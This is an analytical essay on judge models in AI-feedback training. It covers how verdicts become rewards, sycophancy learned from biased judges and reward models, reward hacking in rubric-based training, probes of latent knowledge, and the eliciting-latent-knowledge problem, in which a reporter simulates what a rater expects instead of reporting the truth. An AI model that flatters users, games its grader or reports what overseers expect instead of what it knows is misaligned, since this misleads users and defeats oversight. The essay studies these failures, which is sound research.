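# Judge models in AI feedback: verdicts as behaviour and the latent understanding of values

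## How a model's verdict becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF, or just AI feedback) trains a language model on grades from another language model, called the judge. The judge takes a prompt containing one or more candidate answers and outputs a verdict, which may be a choice between two answers or a score for one. A training algorithm then adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, to make highly graded kinds of answer more likely. Low cost is a large part of the method's appeal. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimated that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

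In an experiment at Meta, a judge favoured agreement over correction, and the policy trained on its scores moved the same way. To study sycophancy, the tendency to shift an answer towards what the user seems to want, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Under such instructions, an answer that goes along with a mistake can outscore one that corrects it. The team trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the judge's scores, once with each value emphasised and once with its opposite emphasised. After 1,000 steps, the policies agreed inappropriately with users in 39.88%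 of test cases when the values were emphasised, 36.93% when their opposites were, and 37.89% with a neutral judge. The effect is modest, and the team had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to produce it. Twenty values drawn at random gave gaps in both directions.

Does a judge model's verdict match the model's internal representation of which answer is better? Where the two differ, what does a policy trained on the verdict learn?

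### The pipeline

AI feedback took its layout from reinforcement learning from human feedback. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes that older method in four steps: people rank a model's outputs, developers combine the rankings, they use the result to build a reward model (a network that gives any answer a single number), and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers with higher numbers. With AI feedback a judge does the ranking. The usual sequence is this:

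1. The policy generates one or more answers to a prompt.
2. The developer's software places the answers in a second prompt, for the judge, along with a standard to grade by. The standard may be a constitution, meaning a set of written principles, or a rubric, meaning a list of criteria that often applies to one prompt only.
3. The judge processes this text, and the software reads off the verdict, often from the probabilities on a few tokens (words or pieces of words).
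4. The developer either trains a reward model on many such verdicts or uses the judge's score itself as the reward.
5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

A judge model can grade answers in two ways. In pairwise comparison, it processes two answers together, and its verdict is a preference between them. In single-answer scoring, it processes one answer, and its verdict is a number on a scale.

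Coyne also distinguishes three roles for a rater's judgment. Raters may extend the designers' own views to cases the designers have no time for, provide independent evidence about some fact, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public. Coyne discusses human raters, but the first two roles also fit a judge model, and whether a verdict is faulty can depend on which role the developer has in mind. Suppose a judge internally represents that an answer is wrong and still scores it higher. The verdict is bad evidence about correctness, but if the designer asked for social harmony above all, it may be what the designer wanted, and the fault then lies in the instructions.

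### Constitutional AI

Anthropic built the first system of this type. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels of harm. They wrote 16 principles, in what they describe as an ad hoc way, and used them in two stages.

In the first stage, which uses no judge, a model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to elicit a harmful answer. The software then prompts the model to criticise its answer under a randomly drawn principle, and then to rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. Bai and colleagues ran four such rounds per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

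The judge enters in the second stage. The fine-tuned model produces two answers to a harmful prompt, and the judge receives the conversation, one of the 16 principles, the two answers labelled (A) and (B), and the words "The answer is:". One principle calls for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label for the pair is the judge's probabilities for (A) and (B) as continuations, rescaled to add up to one, so the judge does not need to write anything. The team collected 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and combined them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They trained a reward model (which they call a preference model) on the mixture and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

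A label of this kind expresses a degree of preference, so pairs labelled 0.55 and 0.95 have the same winner but train the reward model differently. Bai and colleagues found that such graded labels worked much better than zeros and ones, and that the judge's probabilities on a set of test questions matched its rate of correct choices reasonably well. These findings give some support to reading verdicts as degrees of preference.

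They also tried letting the judge reason in writing before it answered. The judge usually picked a winner in its reasoning, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on them gave more extreme responses. To correct this, they clamped the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, so an output of 0.99 became a training label of 0.6. Whatever happens inside the judge, then, the number used in training also depends on how researchers choose to elicit and process its verdict.

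### RLAIF and the order of the answers

Lee and colleagues at Google used AI labels alone and compared them with human labels on summarisation and dialogue. The judge's prompt contains a preamble explaining the task, optional worked examples, the text with its two candidate answers, and a closing phrase such as "Preferred Response=". The software then takes the judge's probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescales them to sum to one.

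An answer can gain an advantage just by being listed first, an effect Lee and colleagues saw mostly with smaller judges. They therefore ran each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time, and averaged the results.

| Order in the prompt | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Value for answer A | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first, B second | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | A |
| B first, A second | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | B |
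| Average of both orders | | | 0.55 | A, narrowly |

The judge fairly firmly prefers A in the first order and prefers B in the second, so a developer who ran only one order would record a different winner depending on which they chose. The average of 0.55 is a sensible compromise, though the judge never output that number under any prompt.

The difference also affects the reward model. Lee and colleagues trained theirs so that the gap between two answers' scores reproduces the label. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the implied probability that A is better is 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). A label of 0.55 therefore corresponds to a score gap of about 0.20 in favour of A. The first order alone would have given a gap of 0.85 in favour of A, and the second a gap of 0.41 in favour of B.

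Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the answers cancels the advantage an answer gets from its position. If the judge favors an answer for flattering the user, averaging doesn't remove that bias, because the answer is equally flattering in either position.

Training a reward model on the labels cannot restore information that the verdicts left out. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that passing preference data through a reward model can only lose information. The explanation it finds best supported for why this two-stage method still works so well is that recognising a good answer is often easier to learn than writing one. The reward model does have knowledge of its own, since it normally starts out as a pretrained language model. But if a judge represented an error and the label does not reflect it, the label does not train the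 reward model to penalise that error.

Reward models can also favour flattery over correction. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, which had learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and compared the scores for a persuasive answer that agrees and one that corrects the user. The reward model scored the agreeing answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it preferred the agreeing answer in 45% of cases. This was a severe test, because the team had selected the agreeing answers from thousands of samples for their persuasiveness. When they placed a request for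 truthful answers before the conversation, the same reward model, with the same weights, picked less sycophantic answers.

### Using the score directly

A reward model learns from answers that an early version of the policy wrote. As training goes on the policy writes different ones, and the scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues avoided this with a variant they named direct RLAIF, in which the judge scores every new answer during training and no reward model comes in between. The prompt requests a rating from 1 to 10. The software reads the probability of each of the ten score tokens and computes a weighted average:

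score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the score is their weighted average, 7.1. The software then rescales the score to lie between −1 and 1; if the rescaling is linear, 7.1 becomes about 0.36. In evaluations by Lee and colleagues, people preferred summaries from a policy trained on these scores to those from a policy of the same size trained through a reward model.

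The training algorithm may transform the number again. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common algorithm that samples several answers to one prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a judge scores four equally good answers 7, 7, 7 and 7.2, with the highest score going to the one that flatters the user. The flattering answer's advantage is about 1.7. It would be the same if the judge had scored that answer 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the lead. So when answers are otherwise equal, a small but consistent bias in the judge's scores can affect the policy as strongly as a large one.

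Most direct scoring now uses rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, calls judge scoring against prompt-specific criteria "a standard way" to train models on tasks whose answers no program can check. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), as with Meta's social harmony rubric, a model writes the criteria that the judge then applies. The model receives a question with a reference answer and lists weighted items under the headings Essential, Important, Optional and Pitfall. An Essential item might cover a safety check whose omission invalidates the response.

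*AdvancedIF* (2025) uses a stricter method. A judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the policy receives a reward of 1 if its answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. Early runs produced reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving its answers. The developers added criteria, including one that checks for artifacts such as "very verbose self-evaluation", and they report that this solved the problem in their experiments. The judge was also trained, and its agreement with human graders was 0.656 after a first stage of training and 0.728 after a second.

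Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Since the score is the reward, any bias in it directly affects training. The equation is useful for studying reward hacking, but its bias term covers two situations that can't be distinguished from the verdicts alone. The judge may have no information that the flattering answer is wrong, or it may represent the error internally but give a verdict that doesn't reflect it. A better-informed judge would help in the first case but might not in the second.

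### Activations, layers and probes

To tell those situations apart, we need to look at the computation that leads to the verdict. A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers that has thousands of entries in large models. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector at every position, partly by bringing in information from earlier positions, so the vector for the last word of an answer can reflect the user's question and the rest of the answer. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. After the final layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. For a pairwise verdict, the developer keeps the probabilities of "1" and "2" and discards everything else.

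A judge's activations may therefore contain information that its verdict does not show. Latent knowledge is information that a model represents internally, whether or not its output reflects it. The internal-output gap is the difference between what researchers can recover from a judge's activations and what its verdict shows.

The basic tool for recovering a judge's latent understanding is a probe, a small classifier that researchers fit to the model's activations without changing the model's own weights. They start with pairs of answers for which they already know the better one, for instance because the other contains an arithmetic error. They run the judge on each pair and save the activation vector from a chosen layer and position. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products, and converts the total into a probability that the first answer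 is better. Researchers find the probe weights that work best on the known pairs, then test the probe on new ones.

Suppose the judge's verdict is right on 70 of 100 new pairs and the probe is right on 85. The probe must then be right and the verdict wrong on at least 15 pairs. This would be evidence of decodability, meaning that the information can be read from the activations. It would be weaker evidence about the judge, because researchers used the correct answers to fit the probe, which may have picked up something that merely accompanies correctness, such as answer length. Even if the probe did detect correctness, the judge may never use that information to produce a verdict. Researchers can also edit the activations to see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the edited activations have causal influence on the verdict. This does not establish causal use, which would mean that the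 judge relied on the information when its activations were unedited.

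## The argument that reward follows what the judge says, and a formal model of it

Researchers can read a judge's activations with a probe, but the software that trains a policy ordinarily doesn't. It receives the verdict and nothing else. An argument about what a policy can learn from its judge starts from that fact:

1. The training software computes an answer's reward from the judge's verdict, without any other information about the judge.
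2. The judge affects the policy only through the reward.
3. Two judges that output the same verdicts on everything they grade during training therefore produce the same policy, however much they differ inside.
4. A judge's verdict can differ from what the judge represents internally about which answer is better.
5. Where it differs, the policy learns from the verdict, and the judge's unexpressed knowledge has no effect.
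6. Some features of an answer raise the verdict without making the answer better. Training makes such a feature more common if the policy is able to produce it.

Steps 1 and 2 describe how developers usually build the pipeline, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 and the first half of step 6 need evidence. The argument can't show how often a judge's verdicts differ from its knowledge, or by how much.

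### The substitution test

Swapping one judge for another is the easiest way to check step 3. Suppose judge A represents in its middle layers that an answer recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, yet scores it 9 out of 10 for its warm tone and neat layout. Judge B has no information about drugs and also gives the answer a 9, for the same reasons. Their scores match on every other answer they grade.

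A developer trains a policy twice, once with each judge, and keeps the starting weights, the prompts and the random numbers the same. In the first batch the policy writes the same answers both times. The judges score them identically, so the training algorithm makes the same update. The two updated policies then write the same answers in the second batch, and so on through every later batch. Training ends with two policies that have identical weights, so Judge A's information about doses made no difference to the result.

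The judges only have to match on texts that come up in training, and may behave quite differently elsewhere. The argument also requires that the developer use the judge only for grading. If a reward model or a policy starts out as a copy of the judge, it can inherit some of the judge's knowledge through the copied weights, and a fair test would replace only the copy that does the grading. If the developer computed the reward from a probe on the judge's activations, step 1 would no longer hold.

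Conversely, the same judge can give different verdicts under two prompts, even though its weights and stored knowledge stay the same. This happened when Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthfulness to the prompt. When the verdicts differ, the training differs too.

The second half of step 6 depends on what the policy controls. The policy controls how long, flattering and confident in tone its answers are. It can't choose where its answer appears in the judge's prompt, so if a judge favours whichever answer comes first, this bias mostly adds noise to the reward. The policy also can't control the wording of the judge's instructions, though that wording can determine how much the judge rewards flattery.

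### Whether understanding human values is enough

Large language models have some grasp of human values, and people have argued over whether that makes it easy to train AI systems towards those values. Barnett (2023) took up the question in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, responding to earlier writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which is known for arguing that advanced AI will be very hard to align with human aims. MIRI's writers often used stories about wishes. In one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a person wants a genie to save their mother from a building but wishes only that she get further away from its centre, which the genie can grant by throwing her out.

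Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected advanced AI to lack an understanding of human values. He is concerned with a different problem, which he calls value identification. This is the problem of obtaining a function that people can use to find out how good an outcome is. A system that understands human values doesn't necessarily provide one, because it might lie or stay silent. He argues that GPT-4 came close to providing such a function, because people could ask it which outcomes were good and get answers nearly as reliable as an average person's. He thinks people could soon use a successor's answers as an adequate "human value function". He adds that this would not make any AI system care about maximising that function.

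A judge model is roughly a practical use of Barnett's function. His distinction between understanding and usable answers matches the one between latent knowledge and verdicts, and he bases his argument on the answers. The substitution test therefore doesn't refute him, but it does mean that his optimism needs evidence about the judge's verdicts, including those on the kinds of response a policy will produce while training for a high score.

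The opposing side takes its slogan from the title of an essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger considers a superintelligent system whose programmers wrote its goal before they fully understood human values. Their imperfect understanding "remains the causal basis of the fully-grown superintelligence's actions", even after the system understands those values completely. Bensinger was writing about programmed goals, but AI feedback is similar in that the judge's verdict directs the training, however well the judge represents what the developer meant. The judge has one advantage over Bensinger's genie, whose understanding could never affect its goal. The judge draws on its grasp of values to apply instructions written in ordinary language, so its understanding can affect its verdict.

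In the replies to Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He considers shaping a system's preferences the theoretically hard part. Another commenter summarized Barnett's position as a short piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good, and Barnett accepted this as reasonably accurate. A critic replied that a program can just as easily dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. Barnett's defenders pointed out that a stranger on the phone is slow and has no context, while a language model built into the system could have all the context. Their reply addresses the stranger's ignorance of the situation, but it doesn't establish that the model's answer reflects everything the model represents.

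The substitution test is a direct problem for Stephen McAleese's reply that a reward model starts out as a pretrained language model and so "should contain everything the pretrained language model knows". It may, but a reward model could contain accurate knowledge of pharmacology and still score answers by their tone, and the policy would then learn tone.

In another exchange in the same discussion, one commenter doubted that training data teach models the values that matter most for controlling a powerful system, such as having a low impact on the world, because people don't have those values in everyday life. Another replied that the data do include them, because people write about such ideas. They disagreed about whether a model encodes these values at all. In a separate exchange, Vojta Kovarik accepted that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but asked whether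 this would still hold under much stronger optimisation. A judge could encode a value well, express it in most verdicts, and still give bad verdicts on the unusual answers that a heavily trained policy writes.

### Young's linear model

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) offers a mathematical model in which encoding a value and expressing it are separate quantities. Lee and colleagues had found that AI feedback works even when the judge is the same size as the policy. In the purest case, one model grades its own answers, and Young tries to explain how it can improve when no information comes in from outside. Young hypothesizes that pretraining on internet text gives a model representations of human values, that the model uses them only partly when it writes, and that a constitution leads it to use more of them when it judges.

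Let h be the vector that represents a prompt and an answer inside the language model, and let ⟨a, b⟩ be the inner product of vectors a and b, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The formal model uses three directions in the space of these vectors.

- v* is the true value direction. The true value of an answer is S = ⟨h, v*⟩ + ε, where ε is random and stands for whatever part of the value the representation leaves out.
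- w is the generation direction. Other things equal, the untrained policy is more likely to write answers with a high ⟨h, w⟩.
- v_c is the constitution direction. A judge prompted with constitution c prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(⟨h₂, v_c⟩ − ⟨h₁, v_c⟩)).

Training on these preferences multiplies the policy's probability for each answer by exp(λ⟨h, v_c⟩) and rescales, where λ measures how hard the training pushes. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, so the generation direction changes from w to

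w + λv_c

This expression does not contain the true value direction v*. Two judges with the same v_c produce the same shift, even if one encodes v* precisely and the other barely encodes it, so the substitution test holds algebraically in the model.

Step 6 also has a counterpart. For small λ, Young shows that the average of any feature of the answers changes by about

λ × covariance of the feature with ⟨h, v_c⟩

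where the covariance is over answers that the untrained policy writes. The formula has no term for whether the feature is desirable. Suppose a policy flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and flattering answers score 0.5 higher on average. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08. With λ at 0.2, flattery rises by 0.016, from 20% to about 21.6%. If flattery is the only thing the score responds to and λ is 10, the full reweighting takes it to about 97%.

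Now let the feature be true value. The condition for improvement, at small λ, becomes

⟨Σ_w v_c, v*⟩ > 0

where Σ_w is the covariance matrix of the representations under the untrained policy. Put in words, training raises the average true value if the judge's score tends to be higher for the better of the policy's answers.

A two-dimensional example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. The first coordinate of h measures true value, so v* = (1, 0), and the second measures how agreeable the tone is. The policy's own direction is w = (0.8, 0.6), and the constitution specifies v_c = (0.28, 0.96), which is mostly tone with a little value. Let λ = 0.5.

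If value and tone vary independently in the policy's answers, each with variance 1, training raises average value by 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.14 and agreeable tone by 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48, so even this poor judge helps a little. But if the policy's more agreeable answers tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between value and tone, then Σ_w v_c = (0.28 − 0.48, 0.96 − 0.14) = (−0.20, 0.82), and average value falls by 0.10 while tone rises by 0.41. The judge is the same in both cases, so whether its verdict direction improves or damages a policy depends on which features go together in the policy's answers.

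The first of these cases also shows that Young words the result loosely. According to the abstract, training improves alignment when the constitution direction correlates with true value better than the generation direction does, but the theorem doesn't require this. In the example, w has a cosine of 0.8 with v* and v_c only 0.28, yet average value still goes up. However, the mix gets worse, because w + λv_c = (0.94, 1.08) has a cosine of about 0.66 with v*. The policy becomes slightly better and much more agreeable. A developer who checked only average quality would see an improvement and might miss the change in what drives the policy's choices.

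Young ran no new experiments and supports the formal model by its fit with earlier findings, such as the finding that language models have a direction governing refusals even before safety training. The paper also proves that harmful constitutions can exist within the formal model. These activate antisocial directions learned from harmful text. Deploying one requires access to the training pipeline, which few outsiders have. Young considers accidents the more realistic danger, and suggests that well-meant instructions about "not being preachy" or respecting users' autonomy might work against safety. The social harmony instructions in Meta's experiment, which gave credit for leaving factual errors alone, came close to such an accident.

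### Value the judge doesn't encode and value it doesn't express

Even an ideal constitution leaves some loss, because the representation leaves out part of the value. Young calculates the loss for a judge that picks the better of two answers. Let true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between an answer's true value and the part of it that the representation carries, ⟨h, v*⟩. The derivation has three steps:

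1. A perfect chooser always takes the better answer. The larger of two independent draws from this distribution averages σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.
2. An ideal judge chooses by ⟨h, v*⟩. Its picks average ρσ/√π, because only a fraction ρ of an advantage in what it encodes carries over, in standard units, to true value.
3. The shortfall is the difference, (1 − ρ)σ/√π.

Young calls this the ceiling on AI feedback and asserts that it extends to whole policies "by standard arguments", which the paper doesn't spell out. The derivation assumes v_c = v*, meaning that the constitution brings out exactly what the judge encodes about value. Step 4 of the argument is the claim that this assumption can fail.

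The calculation extends easily to the case where it does fail, though the extension is not in Young's paper. Let θ be the angle between v_c and v*, and assume that the entries of h are independent normal variables with equal variance. The judge now chooses by ⟨h, v_c⟩, whose correlation with true value is ρ cos θ. Its picks average ρ cos θ × σ/√π, and the total shortfall splits in two:

(1 − ρ cos θ)σ/√π = (1 − ρ)σ/√π + ρ(1 − cos θ)σ/√π

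The encoding loss, (1 − ρ)σ/√π, comes from value that the judge doesn't represent. The expression loss, ρ(1 − cos θ)σ/√π, comes from value that the judge represents but doesn't express in its verdict. With illustrative inputs of σ = 1, ρ = 0.9 and cos θ = 0.7, the encoding loss is about 0.06 and the expression loss is about 0.15.

| How someone chooses between two answers | Average true value of the pick | How often the pick is the better answer |
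|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 50% |
| By the judge's verdict | 0.36 | 72% |
| By everything the judge encodes about value | 0.51 | 86% |
| With perfect knowledge | 0.56 | 100% |

The last column uses the standard result that, for normal variables, a score with correlation r to true value ranks a pair correctly with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. A probe that read out everything this judge encodes about value would be right on 86% of pairs, compared with 72% for the verdict.

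Young concludes that the quality of the judge's representations is the bottleneck, and that a larger judge may help more than extra preference data. In this example, giving the judge perfect representations without changing its angle would raise the average pick by only 0.04, because cos θ also reduces the gain from the new information. Aligning v_c with v* would add 0.15. Some other inputs would reverse the order, so whether a developer should use a larger judge or a better prompt depends on whether the representations or the angle causes the larger loss.

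### What fails when the assumptions do

Several of Young's assumptions are easy to relax. Young shows that even if true value is a smooth but curved function of the representation, training still helps at small λ when the judge's score and true value have a positive covariance over the policy's answers. If the entries of h have unequal variances or correlate with one another, the reasoning stays the same, but the formulas include a covariance matrix and the cosine in the split must account for the covariances.

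Values that have an ideal amount are a harder case. An answer can have too little detail or too much, and Young gives assertiveness and formality as further examples. Suppose the ideal level of detail is 5 and a policy averages 3. A judge that always scores the more detailed answer higher helps at first, while the average rises to 5. If training continues until the average is 8, the answers are further from the ideal than when it started. No single direction is always better for these values, which Young accepts as a limitation. This is a problem for judge models because a judge might always reward length and thoroughness.

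There may also be several true value directions, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Young finds that, when features are independent and have equal variance, the constitutions that improve both values span an angle of 180° minus the angle between the two values, within the plane that contains them. If the values are 60° apart, that angle is 120°, so a random direction in the plane would improve both only a third of the time. Young says most constitutions improve both in such cases, which could be right only if people who write constitutions choose directions much better than chance would.

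The model also assumes that a constitution selects a direction, but it can't predict which one. As Young acknowledges, predicting this would require a theory of how prompts work inside language models, which doesn't exist. The model gives each constitution one fixed direction, v_c. If swapping the answers' order or adding a user's opinion rotates that direction, then each conversation has its own v_c, and the single angle θ becomes an average that can hide large errors on particular kinds of prompt.

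The improvement condition holds for small λ, and real training may go well beyond that range. The covariances describe answers that the untrained policy writes, so they are weak evidence about the answers it writes after thousands of updates. Young leaves reward hacking and other failures of the training process out of the model, so the result does not rule out a policy that learns to exploit its judge. If the trained policy becomes the judge for the next round, the same constitution may select a different direction, possibly a worse one.

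Finally, v* stands for a single true standard of value. Young concedes that people disagree about values, and that "alignment" in the model means agreement with whatever values pretraining encoded. The mathematics does not show that those values are the right ones.

### Four objections

A judge computes its verdict from its representations, so if it represents one answer as better, it will usually pick that answer. Bai and colleagues' finding that a judge's probabilities roughly matched its rate of correct choices supports this, as does the fact that AI feedback produces usable assistants. In the model, this means cos θ may be close to 1.

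The argument is compatible with all of this. It allows that verdicts can be informative and claims only that a judge's understanding has to affect the verdict to do any good. If cos θ were 0.99 for every judge and every prompt, the argument would still be sound but would matter little in practice. But "usually" is less reassuring in training than in a single comparison, because training selects for high scores. With ρ cos θ at 0.63, choosing the best-scoring of two answers falls short of perfect choice by 0.21. Choosing the best-scoring of 100 falls short by about 0.93 at the same correlation, because a perfect chooser gains much more from the larger pool.

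The correlation may also change during training. As training removes bad answers, the remaining answers are closer in quality, so more of the difference between their scores comes from features such as tone. Some training algorithms, such as GRPO, then magnify these small score differences.

"Unexpressed knowledge" may just be behaviour under a different prompt. People often say that a judge knew an answer was wrong because the same model points out the error when asked directly. This compares two outputs and requires no claim about hidden representations. The remedy would be to grade with the better prompt.

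This is partly right, and a developer who can find a prompt that brings out the missing information should use it. The substitution test still applies, because the reward depends on the prompt the developer used, not on one that would have worked better. There may also be knowledge that no prompt brings out. Young defines a "promptable set" as every way of scoring answers that some constitution could produce. A judge could encode human values perfectly and still fall short if no text makes it score answers accordingly.

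We can divide the expression loss again, into a part that a better prompt would recover and a part that no prompt would. Suppose the developer's prompt gives cos θ = 0.7 and the best possible prompt would give 0.9. Of the loss of 0.15, a better prompt would recover about 0.10, and the remaining 0.05 would be out of reach for prompting. Someone who counts only behaviour as evidence of knowledge might refuse to call that remainder knowledge, and researchers would need to examine activations to argue otherwise. To recover the first part, a developer needs an independent way to tell which prompt gives better verdicts. Where people can't check the answers, the developer faces the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

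Human raters have the same gap. A tired rater may notice an error and let it pass, or give a pleasant answer a high mark against their better judgment. Steps 1 to 3 apply unchanged to people, because two raters who give the same labels train the same reward model, whatever they privately think. Human preferences can also be unstable, so if the argument is used against AI judges in particular, it may seem to count against human raters too.

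A developer choosing between human raters and AI judges should compare the quality of their labels, because this argument doesn't itself favour human raters. But the two differ in ways that affect what to do about the gap. With fifty human raters, mistakes peculiar to one person partly cancel out, whereas fifty verdicts from one judge under one prompt share any bias that the prompt brings out. People share biases too, which is one reason reward models trained on human labels can favour flattery. When the judge and the policy are copies of one model, values that the judge encodes poorly are likely to be encoded poorly in the policy as well. Young therefore recommends human feedback for values that pretraining encodes poorly, such as norms that emerged after the training data ended. An advantage of AI judges is that researchers can read and edit their activations, which they can't do with human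 raters, and so may be able to find and use knowledge that a judge doesn't express.

Stronger judges might close the gap without special effort. Barnett expected models to become steadily more reliable at telling good outcomes from bad ones. Young cites Lee and colleagues' result that label quality fell by 4% when they replaced the largest judge they tested with a smaller one, and by another 11% with a smaller one still. Young attributes this to larger models encoding values more accurately, which raises ρ.

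Comparisons of this kind measure only outputs, so they can't separate better encoding from better expression. Nothing in the model implies that θ should shrink as ρ grows. If ρ rises from 0.9 to 1 and cos θ stays at 0.7, the total shortfall drops from 0.21 to 0.17, but the expression loss rises from 0.15 to 0.17 because the judge has more knowledge to leave unexpressed. Greater capability could move θ either way. A stronger judge may follow a constitution more faithfully, but it may also be better at picking up what a user hopes to hear. If its verdicts favour what the user hopes to hear, the extra capability will lead it to reward more precise flattery.

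Developers can train the judge instead of waiting for a better one, as *AdvancedIF* did. Training on human graders' labels moves the judge's verdicts closer to those labels. If the graders know something that their labels leave out, the judge learns to leave it out too.

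## The judge's verdict and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

The difficulty with training a judge on graders' labels is a case of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when the people training it can't check the report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem using an imaginary vault.

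### The vault and its two reporters

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. People rate the predicted videos, and a search procedure picks actions whose videos look good. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so the raters depend on the video.

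Suppose one plan keeps the diamond safe, and another lets a thief take it but makes the camera show a diamond anyway. The videos look alike, so the raters score them alike. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show unless it represented the tampering somewhere. The predictor therefore contains information that the raters need but that its output leaves out.

The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can train it only on scenes that people can label with confidence. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

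- The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and answers from that.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude after seeing the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

In the training scenes, people can tell what happened, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. When someone has tampered with the camera in a way that people can't detect, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there.

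Labelling mistakes make the problem worse. If people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong in a predictable way, a perfect translator will disagree with 20 labels and a perfect simulator with none, so training favours the simulator.

Better labels only partly solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having the person who did the tampering label the scene, since that person knows what happened. This would catch a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer, but not one that simulates a very thorough observer who checks every trick a human could think of. They see a similar problem with using AI assistants to teach the labellers new science, because the predictor may still understand something that the assisted labellers don't. These are worst-case arguments, in which they reject a training method if it fails in any plausible case, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary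 training would find.

### A formal version

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it gives the value to which the model assigns the highest probability. They replace the human simulator with an evaluation simulator, which answers with its grader's best guess. The grader can be a person or another model, so the definition covers AI feedback.

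Their first theorem concerns an evaluator that makes learnable mistakes during training. In that case, every model that does as well as possible under the evaluator's feedback, including after changes in the environment, is an evaluation simulator. The second concerns an evaluator that is always right during training but would be wrong somewhere else. Training may still produce the simulator, as long as the training method does not favour one model over another that performs equally well.

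Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with a model that labels code as correct or incorrect. If an engineer labels every training example correctly, the model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would call it correct. Both fit the training data, so the data can't show which one the model learned, but they give different answers when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to notice.

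The second theorem shows only that a simulator may result, not how often one would. It also doesn't rule out methods that aren't indifferent, such as ones that use activations as well as behaviour. And it assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not be true of a very advanced system.

### The verdict as a report

In AI feedback, the judge's verdict plays the same role as the reporter, since the developer relies on it to compare answers that nobody has checked. Judges learn from human-written text and often from human ratings. When the prompt ends with "The better answer is", a likely continuation is the answer a typical rater would choose. A verdict could come from translating what the judge represents about the two answers, or from predicting the rater's choice.

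A judge might compare two proofs, one confident and elegant but with a sign error in the middle, the other clumsy but correct. A typical rater misses the error and prefers the first. A judge that predicts raters' preferences will also choose the first, even if its activations represent the error, and its verdict will reward the policy for writing elegant but wrong proofs.

Developers often test judges by their agreement with human labels, but this test can rank a judge that predicts what raters will say above one that reports the correct answer. If raters are right on 90 of 100 pairs, a judge that is always correct agrees with them 90% of the time, while one that predicts them perfectly agrees 100% of the time. To tell the two apart, a developer needs pairs that raters tend to get wrong and for which someone has independently established the right answer.

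Some instructions require the judge to simulate a person, such as the wise and friendly one in Bai and colleagues' principle. That person is better than a typical rater, but the judge is still predicting someone's opinion. Young describes constitutions as a partial answer to ELK for values, but concedes that a prompt may bring out a proxy that merely satisfies its wording.

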